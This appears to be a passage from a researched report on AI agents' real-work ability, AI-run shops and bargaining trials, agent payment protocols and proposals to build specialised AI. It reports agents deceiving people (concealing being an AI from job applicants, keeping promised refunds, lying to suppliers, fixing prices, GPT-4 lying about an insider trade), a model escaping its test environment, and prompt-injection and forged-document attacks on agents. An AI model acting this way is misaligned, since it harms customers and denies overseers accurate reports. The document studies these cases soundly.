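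Tests on everyday office work support the same conclusion. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the stronger claim that METR-style estimates far exceed AI's time horizons on real research work. He bases this on figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. He puts a METR-style 80% horizon for the best models of September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's figures and 177 times the roughly 9 minutes implied by Google's. When he compares estimates for the same models, the ratios are 33 and 41.

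Naam's source converted the 26.7 hours from scores on Epoch's index. METR did not measure it, and the conversion could be well off. Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone to complete, an objection Naam discusses. Even if these problems made the ratio of 33 five times too high, the horizon on real work would still be less than a sixth of the METR-style estimate.

The lower figures are the better guide for a complex transaction, such as buying a warehouse. No automatic score measures how well the buyer judges the seller's honesty or decides when to abandon the deal, and the buyer may not learn for years whether the price was sensible. METR's tasks also leave out most dealings with other people, which trials of agents in shops and markets test more directly.

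### How far to trust the numbers

METR doesn't claim that its time horizons apply to all work. It found similar growth in other fields, but the horizons themselves differed greatly, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Agents also did much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it, because code can pass its tests and still be unfit to use.

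Estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid human measurement for 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Measurements were scarcest for long tasks, which matter most for current models. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The people it timed also lacked an employee's knowledge of the project, so METR compares its two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours. An experienced colleague might do the same work faster.

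ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for such errors. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%, because the times of successful attempts understate the difficulty of tasks that many professionals fail. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, as expected, since an error that halves every horizon leaves the ratios between them unchanged. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

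The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, though the model was unchanged. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They warn that difficulty could also level off or rise sharply over some ranges of longer tasks, and that METR's usual curve would not show this.

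*How to game the METR plot* goes further and argues that the steady exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve, given that developers are trying to improve at the kinds of task METR uses. Developers' focus on those tasks is a fair reason for caution. But the curve contains no release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so it can't determine how soon a better model appears. The speed of the trend is an observation about the models, even if the exact horizons depend on the tasks and the curve.

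Whether a 50% success rate is low depends partly on how often people succeed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* estimates from METR's data that its human testers would complete only 22% of 16-hour tasks. METR thinks the testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks, so 22% is probably too low for employees whose jobs depend on the result. Even so, people don't always succeed at week-long software tasks. A more practical concern is that a business can't tell from a 50% average whether the agent will succeed at its particular task.

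### Which horizon to use

An attacker can often tolerate a low success rate. If an agent has a 2% chance of breaking into any one company, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 200 companies has a 98% chance of getting into at least one. An assessor of this kind of misuse should therefore use the 50% or even the 10% horizon, because the 80% horizon is far too reassuring. For the agent with a 40-hour horizon, the 10% horizon ranges from 133 to 513 hours across the three curves, so direct tests on realistic attacks are better evidence than a curve.

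Retrying the same target helps less than trying new ones. Under METR's earlier measurements, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, a model given five attempts would succeed at least once on 97% of tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, and a 50% chance per attempt on the mixed third, the figure is only 66%, because more attempts don't help on the tasks it always fails. Retrying also works only when failure has no serious consequences. An attacker whose first mistake would alert the defenders needs a much more reliable agent.

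The 50% horizon also suits work that is quick to check. If an engineer can tell in an hour whether an agent has done a week-long programming job well, a failed attempt wastes little of their time. When checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, the same agent may save no time.

Business processes that run without such checks need a horizon at high reliability, and even 80% is too low for most of them. At 80%, a company that gives an agent 1,000 invoices a month would have 200 failures. The household-claims model got 99.5% of its decisions right. METR publishes no horizon for that level, and estimates from the curves differ widely, so the company has to measure the horizon on its own tasks.

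An agent tends to succeed or fail consistently at a given task, which frustrates an attacker but can help a company, because repeated trials can separate the jobs the agent nearly always completes from those it doesn't. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the task length at which models had a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. The company can give the reliable jobs to the agent and keep the rest for its staff. It should repeat the trials whenever the model or the work changes.

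## AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate

Allianz expected complex transactions to be a job for future strong AI. Since 2025, several companies have tested this by giving AI agents real money and real customers. The agents have haggled over second-hand goods, opened shops and hired staff. Most of the shops have lost money, and people still handle many of the steps that are hard to reverse.

### Shops run by agents

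In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs acted as its wholesaler and filled the shelves.

According to Anthropic, Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

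A second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the company moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, let it see what it had paid for each item, and made it research prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The model and the tools changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed, although Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes.

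Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop Claudius from giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses, so one was a poor check on the other.

Andon Labs then opened a full-size shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026. Its manager is an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, and it watches the shop through security cameras.

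Reports conflict on how much the store lost. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, puts the loss at $62,000 in four months. Schäfer, citing a German press report and Andon's public accounts, writes in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that just under $62,000 remained. Schäfer is almost certainly right, because a reporter from the local news site SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found about $60,000 left in September. The budget had therefore shrunk by about $38,000.

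The true loss may be larger. Schäfer gives revenue of about $25,000 from 800 products, so the shop must have spent about $63,000 for its balance to fall as it did. But its AI use cost $26,000, and Good Morning America reported rent of about $7,500 a month, or $30,000 over four months, and early spending of about $15,000 on stock. These costs total about $71,000 before wages. Either Andon Labs paid some bills from other funds or some were still unpaid, and Huxiu mentions overdue rent. The shop would have lost money even if the AI had been free, because its sales did not cover the rent.

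Some of Luna's mistakes were poor retail decisions. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Luna ordered too many candles. It also charged $48 for a book with a printed price of $25. It told the staff to leave off price tags and have customers ask for each price by telephone, but they ignored the instruction and labelled the goods.

Other mistakes came from poor memory. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. Mona, an agent that Andon Labs put in charge of a café in Stockholm, had similar trouble. It runs on Google's Gemini and started with $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity, internet and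 a permit for outdoor seating, then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs attributes this to old orders dropping out of the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, so that the agent forgot what it had bought.

By May, the Stockholm café run by the AI Mona had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. Ordinary opening costs could have explained the gap then, but that explanation is harder to accept after seven months. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that on most days the café made fewer than ten sales, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café earned.

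These trials are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes agents make than of how far they lag behind people. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and Andon Labs has no identical shop with a human manager for comparison. Luna's model is also older and weaker than the best models of late 2026.

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 makes models easier to compare because each one starts with $500 and runs the same simulated vending machine for a year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. These scores show fast progress but not the current limit, because stronger models have since replaced both.

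### Agents that bargain with each other

Agents have done better at bargaining, at least over small sums. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told an AI interviewer what they would sell or might buy, and at what prices. Each then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised goods and negotiated on Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each, and the employees met to hand over the goods. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

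Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run counted. In two of the other runs, it secretly gave about half of the participants a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, differences of 12–13% of the average price. One broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, with the same buyer and seller.

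The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice, and they rated their deals as just as fair as the others did. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Customer satisfaction is therefore a poor test of a bargaining agent, and a business would learn more by having two agents negotiate over the same goods.

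Project Deal was an easy market because the traders were colleagues who expected to meet afterwards, and no one was trying to cheat. The agents had little information about their owners, and one bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

In larger markets, agents also face the problem of deciding whom to bargain with. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) simulated a market in which 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. The customlers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that higher quality did. If real shopping agents behave like this, companies will compete to answer first, and buyers will lose much of the benefit of an agent that could compare hundreds of offers.

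### Which steps still need people

A transaction has several parts, and agents have not progressed equally in all of them.

| Part of the transaction | What agents did in the trials | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the other party | Found suppliers, painters, job applicants and buyers | Referred some local sellers to Luna |
| Bargaining | Agreed prices for used goods and terms with local sellers | Set budgets and asking prices in Project Deal |
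| Committing | Closed small deals and ordered stock | Signed the shop's lease, employed its staff and carried out the dismissal |
| Paying | Collected customers' money and spent from a company card | Checked Claudius's purchases and settled the Project Deal accounts |
| Delivering | Tracked orders and gave staff instructions | Moved the goods and served customers |
| Resolving disputes | Answered complaints and gave refunds | Stopped unlawful plans and took back control from impostors |

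Agents are probably most advanced at finding someone to trade with. Luna found painters on the review site Yelp and sent them an inquiry, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. In a post under its own name, *On Running a Real Business*, Luna reported consignment deals (where a shop sells goods on behalf of their owner) within 13 days of opening. An agent's account of its own success is weak evidence, but Schäfer confirms that local artists and traders now sell tea, ceramics and children's books in the shop on terms that Luna negotiated.

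These agents depend on people for delivery because they can't handle objects, and they also misjudge physical things. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a stray coaster and asked an employee, Felix Carson, to pick it up. Carson told *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted by Slashdot, that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. SFGate's reporter complained that people still had to approve Luna's decisions. Describing the store as "run by AI" therefore overstates how much of the work Luna does alone.

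Authority to commit differs from the other parts because it is a permission, not a skill. In the second phase, Claudius had no access to a payment system because Anthropic wanted it to check with a person before every purchase, whereas Luna has a corporate card. The difference reflects how much risk each company accepted. Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works in the San Francisco shop so that nobody's livelihood depends on Luna's judgement alone.

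### Customers who trick the agent

An agent with better retail judgement would still be vulnerable to customers who lie to it. In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic's staff talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods. When a customer pointed out that nearly all its customers were entitled to a discount, Claudius agreed to stop offering them, but it started again within days. In the second phase, an employee claimed without evidence that many colleagues had voted for a particular name for the chief-executive agent. Claudius believed this, confused the choice of name with the choice of chief executive, and announced that a member of staff had become head of the business.

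In late 2025, Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test a vending machine in their newsroom run by an AI agent called Claudius. The reporters got Claudius to give away its entire stock. One of them showed it a forged document stating that the business existed to bring joy to the newspaper's staff, and fake board minutes suspending all for-profit sales and the chief-executive agent's powers.

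Later agents seem harder to fool. About 25 journalists at Fortune (2026) tried to get a newer Andon agent, Vendo, to misbehave before a conference. It refused to buy firearms or marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter that was written on hotel notepaper and named senior staff. But a false claim to a discount is harder to refuse than a request for a gun, because some customers are entitled to discounts and the agent has to work out which ones.

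Dishonest businesses can also attack a buyer's agent. Bansal and colleagues let some sellers in their simulated market use tactics ranging from invented awards to prompt injection, which hides instructions to the agent in text it reads, such as a product description. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these tactics. With the older GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection diverted every payment to the dishonest sellers.

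A business can prevent some of this without a better model. If its checkout program rejects any price below cost, or accepts rule changes only from a manager's own account, forged meeting minutes will not override it.

### Agents that mislead other people

In other cases the agent itself behaved badly. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna chose not to tell some job applicants it was an AI when it judged that telling them would make hiring harder. According to the headline of SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026), it also paid female employees less. With so few employees, a pay gap could have an innocent cause, but the law may require an employer to show one.

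Agents sometimes make false statements that bring no advantage. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog said that it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that the agent was playing the part of a person online. This was harmless, but inventing a car's repair history during a sale could be serious.

Vending-Bench has produced clearer cases of deception for profit. Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and reported in February 2026 that the agent promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money. It also falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them. In a version with competing machines, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices. No real customer lost money. The model had the best score at the time, so a buyer choosing an agent by its profits would have picked one that cheated.

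### How a payment system proves that the user agreed

A shop that receives an order from an agent needs to know that a real customer authorised it. In September 2025, Google published one way to prove this, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), with support from more than 60 companies, including Mastercard and PayPal. AP2 relies on digital signatures. The customer's phone signs the order with a secret key it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if someone changes the price after signing, even by a cent.

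For a customer who asks an agent to find an office chair and stays to approve the purchase, the process works like this:

1. The agent records the request in an "intent mandate" and looks for a chair.
2. The shop draws up an order with the exact chair, price and delivery terms, and signs it. This commits the shop to those terms.
3. The phone shows the order to the customer, who approves it, for instance with a fingerprint. The phone signs it, which creates a "cart mandate".
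4. A payment company that already holds the customer's card details supplies what the shop needs to charge the card, so the agent never has to see the card number.
5. A "payment mandate" tells the bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present. The bank can use this to decide whether to allow the payment.

The customer can also let the agent buy on its own by signing the intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as two concert tickets for no more than €200 in total. The agent then completes the purchase when it finds a match.

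The signatures leave a record that is hard to forge, which is useful if the customer later denies having ordered the chair. They do not show that the purchase was sensible. A prompt injection could steer the agent to an overpriced chair, and the customer, who never saw the alternatives, might approve it. A dishonest shop can sign a valid order and send nothing. People who approve many orders a week may stop reading them, as happens with other repetitive checks.

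An agent that buys on its own carries more risk, because the customer's instructions have to cover situations the customer did not think of. An instruction to buy "two tickets under €200" does not rule out seats behind a pillar. A price limit caps the loss on each purchase, but 1,000 customers with the same limit could still lose €200,000 together if one false listing deceived all their agents.

AP2 would not have helped Claudius either. Claudius's main problem was agreeing to prices that were too low, and a signed order would have made those prices harder to take back. Who bears the loss when an agent signs a bad deal is a legal question.

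### Use outside the trials

Figures for AI in commerce can differ enormously depending on whether they count all sales that AI influenced or only purchases that agents started. The software company Salesforce estimated that AI and agents influenced about $262 billion of online sales worldwide in the 2025 holiday season, roughly a fifth of the total. That estimate includes sales in which software merely recommended a product or answered a question. In December 2025 the card company Visa reported only hundreds of completed purchases that agents had started through its programme with partners.

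Handing a whole business to agents is at an even earlier stage. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, which lets other people run an organisation with its agents and gives those agents email, banking and a web browser. Slashdot describes it as a research preview with a waiting list.

### The portfolio agent, eight years later

In Allianz's hypothetical example, a portfolio program met its profit target by finding that illegal activities paid better. The closest parallel in Project Vend was a contract for onions. An engineer asked Claudius to fix a price for onions to be bought in January. The chief-executive agent called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. A 1958 American law bans such contracts. Both agents were ready to go ahead, but they cancelled when another employee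 told them about the ban.

A customer suggested the onion contract, and neither agent was looking for an illegal profit. The agents failed to check the law, and a legal review before signing would have caught the problem. The program in Allianz's example was more dangerous because it found the illegal option by itself and its goal favored that option.

Researchers have seen that behaviour in simulations. One example is the price-fixing in Vending-Bench, which followed from a goal much like Allianz's, to make a profit with no clear limit on how. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes a closer parallel to the Allianz case. GPT-4 played a stock trader at a struggling firm and received a secret tip about a merger from a colleague. It usually traded on the tip, although it had been told that management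 disapproved of insider trading, and then gave its manager a false reason for the trade.

No agent in these trials managed real investments, so the trials do not show how often a portfolio agent would break the law. The hacking incidents of 2026 do show that agents sometimes take harmful actions against real organisations to complete a task. A firm that lets an agent trade should therefore restrict which assets and accounts the agent can use, and not rely on an instruction to obey the law. It should also have someone compare the agent's explanations with its trades, since GPT-4's report to its manager would have looked normal.

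### One threshold or many skills

The ability to handle complex transactions turned out not to distinguish general AI from task-specific AI well. Agents could bargain over a bicycle in 2025, but in 2026 they still could not reliably remember what they had ordered for a café. Andon's co-founder Axel Backlund told Good Morning America that Luna could do each of a shopkeeper's tasks individually, but that something "more strategic" might be missing.

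Allianz's idea is still partly right. A specialised program can value a building or match a buyer with a seller, but a long deal tends to raise questions that nobody planned for. Mona obtained a permit for outdoor seating, while Luna still had not obtained one for its awning and sign after about four months. The onion contract required legal knowledge that few people would expect to use in an office shop. Breadth is valuable in these situations, as long as the agent notices when it needs a particular piece of knowledge.

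An assessor can therefore learn more by examining each part of a transaction than by asking whether the agent counts as general AI. The strictest limits belong on signing and paying. Andon Labs set a similar limit when its founders signed the company's three-year lease themselves. At the reported rent, the lease was worth about $270,000, far more than anything Luna is known to have bought.

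## Whether to build specialised systems instead of general ones

Limits on signing and paying restrict what an agent may do but don't narrow its abilities. Some researchers would go further and avoid building systems that combine so many abilities. They disagree about whether to restrict a system's breadth, autonomy or goals.

### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected to the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a text or designing an engine part. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection can grow to cover any task customers bring. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler said that "comprehensive" in his term takes the place of "general" in AGI. His proposal still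 includes agents, but as products for particular jobs.

Drexler's proposal restricts each system's goals but not its knowledge. A good translation system may need to know a lot of chemistry, history and psychology, but its job ends when it delivers the text, so it gains nothing by collecting money or resisting shutdown. The proposal also separates building a service from running it, so customers get the version that testers examined rather than one that keeps changing itself. Independent services can check each other, for example when one designs a bridge and another looks for flaws.

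Drexler thinks we would lose almost nothing by building specialised services instead of one all-purpose agent, because the services together could do everything the agent could. The customer would, however, lose the convenience of setting an open-ended goal and leaving the system to pursue it. Drexler also accepts that criminals could use the services, and that someone could use them to build a dangerous agent.

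### Keeping three properties apart

Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the most dangerous systems are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent (competent at cognitive tasks). He would let developers build systems with one of these properties, or with two if they took more care. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow, while AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is expert at a narrow task and takes no actions.

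Aguirre wants strict liability for systems that combine all three, which means the developer pays for harm even if nobody can prove it was careless. Developers could escape this by showing that their system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. He also proposes licensing tiers:

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
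| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety plan | A safety case that guarantees limited risk, and an off-switch nobody can remove |
| Above a computing limit | Banned | Banned |

The computing limit starts at 10²⁷ operations for training, or 10²⁰ per second in use. Aguirre notes that the computation needed for a given result in image recognition has fallen about 2.5-fold a year. If the same held for the most capable models, after five years developers could match the performance of a 10²⁷ training run with about 10²⁵ operations. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and Aguirre concedes that it might not stay useful for long.

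In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that people "may lose surprisingly little" without general systems, because scientists with powerful tools could still make most of the discoveries. He admits that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but he thinks waiting is worth it because people can still enjoy the benefits later, whereas a catastrophe could be permanent. That is a strong argument for a short delay, but roughly 60 million people die every year, and those who die waiting for a cure will not benefit from it.

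The proposal has also become harder to carry out since Aguirre published it in March 2025. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra is general and can work through long tasks with little supervision. The dispute over AGI is partly about whether such an agent is expert across a broad enough range to count as strong in all three. Governments that adopt the plan now might have to withdraw products that companies already rely on.

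### A system that predicts but does not act

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that people can lose control of an AI only if it has intelligence, goals and ways to act. They propose a "Scientist AI" with unrestricted intelligence but no goals, which could act only by stating how probable an answer is.

It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. In symbols, the probability of an answer Y to a question X is

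$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid D)\, P(Y \mid X, T)$$

Here D is the data and T is a theory. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and is short. Suppose two theories of a chemical plant are equally well supported. According to one, opening a valve is harmless, and according to the other, it causes an explosion 40% of the time. The Scientist AI would put the risk at 20%. An ordinary neural network might settle on the first theory and report no risk, because both theories fit its training data equally well.

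This makes the system useful as a guardrail. An agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the chance of harm, and a program blocks the action if the chance exceeds a set limit. In the valve example, a limit of 1% would keep the valve shut. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent might find a way round it. A company would therefore need a second system at least as capable as the agent.

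The Scientist AI gives up the ability to carry anything out. It could identify the most informative experiment, but a person or another machine would have to run it. A more immediate problem is that nobody has built one at the scale of today's leading models. Researchers have tested the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields. Bengio and colleagues plan to begin by adapting an existing model as a guardrail.

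Removing a system's goals also does not stop a user from adding them back. Someone could repeatedly ask what an agent would do next to reach some goal, use a simple program to carry out each answer, and feed back the results. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and want the system to screen both the questions it receives and its answers for danger. They also call for laws, since no technical measure is enough by itself.

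### Whether specialists perform better

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) recommend specialised systems because they expect them to work better, not because they think they are safer. They argue that a system with limited computing power does best when it uses that power for one job. Training on unrelated tasks can make a model worse at each of them, an effect called negative transfer. Their main example is AlphaFold, which greatly improved the prediction of protein shapes by concentrating on that problem. Instead of building one system to do everything, they would combine specialised systems where a job needs several.

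Advocates of specialised systems also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best on every possible problem. But that includes problems with no pattern to learn. The tasks people care about have much in common, so one method could still be best at nearly all of them.

The proposal's goal is an AI that can learn to outdo people at anything they can do, and to do useful tasks they cannot. Its measure of success is how fast the AI learns. Each skill may be narrow, but the system that learns them is general, and an assessor could not list what it might learn next. For safety purposes, the proposal therefore restricts AI much less than its title suggests.

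Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to the claim that even human intelligence is specialised, arguing that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people seem general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Risk assessment does not depend on who is right, because the human range of abilities is already enough to run a fraud or break into a network.

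Medicine offers a direct test of whether specialised models perform better, because companies sell both general language models and versions trained further on medical text. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared 38 models on clinical cases and found that the general ones consistently did better. But the medical models did well for their size, so some of the gap may come from the general models being larger.

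*CareMedEval dataset* (2025) largely avoids the problem of size by comparing specialised models with the general models they came from. On questions about scientific articles, only one pair differed significantly. In *HIVMedQA* (2025), which tested advice on treating HIV, Google's MedGemma often came second, but no other medical model beat the general ones. The paper suggests that narrow training can reduce the flexibility a model needs for ambiguous cases, and that medical texts lack much of the informal language used in clinics.

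More recent results are less one-sided. On one part of *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical test, the specialised HuatuoGPT-o1-72B averaged 61.3%, slightly above the large general model DeepSeek-V3 at 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer general model, averaged about 71–72%. Extra medical training can apparently make a model competitive with earlier general models, but newer ones may overtake it.

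By contrast, in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), doctors compared answers to questions that had come up during patient care and ranked OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for clinicians, first. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such comparisons. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites both a study in which general models outperformed clinical tools on benchmarks and a published reply arguing that the benchmarks were too limited to support a broad conclusion.

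These results show that extra medical text adds little to a strong language model, but not that specialisation fails everywhere. AlphaFold learned mainly from protein structures rather than the kind of text used to train chatbots, and its advantage came from a design made for predicting them. A developer who avoids general models for safety reasons may therefore lose little in protein science but quite a lot in work that consists of reading and reasoning about text.

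### When services join up

A collection of narrow systems can become general even if none of its parts is. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls this possibility "patchwork AGI". For example, one agent might read title deeds, a second value buildings, a third negotiate and a fourth make payments. Together they could buy a warehouse, although each would pass an assessment as a narrow tool. Shared protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, let systems from different companies use common tools and pass work to each other.

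In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically that a system that divides work among specialised agents can handle varied tasks more efficiently than one large model, and they recommend such systems as a path to AGI. Drexler offered a similar structure as an alternative to an AGI agent.

Testing specialised systems individually is not enough to reveal what they can do together. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which better message routing alone can make a group of unchanged agents start working as an organisation. The number of combinations also makes testing difficult. An assessor can test 20 services individually, but they form 190 pairs and 6,840 possible chains of three.

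Drexler intended the collection to be general. He argues that it need not behave like a single agent with a will of its own, and that people can inspect or cut the connections between services. But he warns that linked services might develop unplanned agent-like behaviour, and he calls for more research on preventing it. Aguirre would also allow general systems made of narrow parts if people kept strict control of the whole.

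This reply is convincing when one company runs all the services and can see the messages between them. It is much weaker when agents from a dozen companies hire each other over the internet, because no one is responsible for the combined system. *Distributional AGI Safety* points out that high costs of deploying agents would keep such networks sparse. Making connections cheaper helps businesses but removes this unintended safeguard.

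### Why tools tend to become agents

A tool can differ very little from an agent. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of "tool AI", used Google Maps as his example. The program works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. If developers can choose whether a system displays a plan or carries it out, customers can press them to build one that carries it out.

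Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs will become agents that act on their own, because having a person approve each step slows everything down. If a report takes 50 minutes of computing and 10 minutes of human checking, removing the person saves a sixth of the time. If the computer becomes ten times faster, computing takes 5 minutes but checking still takes 10, so removing the person saves two-thirds of the time. A company therefore gains more by removing the person as the AI improves.

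People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

Gwern's second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to try next. It can also act as a tool and only answer questions when that works best, so in principle it should never do worse than one. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. It mentions an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

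A tool might even recommend that its owner put it in charge. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it take control.

Bengio and colleagues dispute the claim that learning well requires an agent. Their proposed system could predict how much each possible experiment would teach it, and human scientists could then run the best one. In principle, this answers the argument that agents are more intelligent, but not the argument that they are faster, since people still do the work. So far, AI companies have largely done what Gwern predicted. They train their models by trial and error on long tasks, and they sell agents because customers want finished work.

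But the economic argument is weaker for slow, valuable transactions. If buying a warehouse takes six weeks of work and a person spends an hour approving the contract, removing the person saves less than half a percent of the working time. A firm that buys buildings therefore has time for a check that would be too slow for a firm that trades shares in microseconds. Gwern also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents. Aguirre's liability rules are meant to slow it by making unsupervised agents expensive when they cause harm.

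### A general model confined to one job

Many businesses do something in between. They take a general model and confine it to one job, such as answering a bank's customers. The methods differ in what they remove:

| Method | What it removes | What comes back if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to stick to the job | Most accidental misuse | Any ability the model has, for a user who talks it out of the instructions |
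| A filter on questions and answers | Dangerous requests it recognises | The same requests in a disguise it misses |
| Limited access to files, tools and accounts | Actions that need the missing access | Whatever a leaked password or wrong setting lets the model reach |
| A smaller model trained only for the job | Many of the abilities themselves | Little, unless someone trains it again |

Only the last method produces a task-specific system. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can build one by training on limited data or by distillation, in which a small model learns one skill from a large one. They still warn that several narrow agents might work together in harmful ways.

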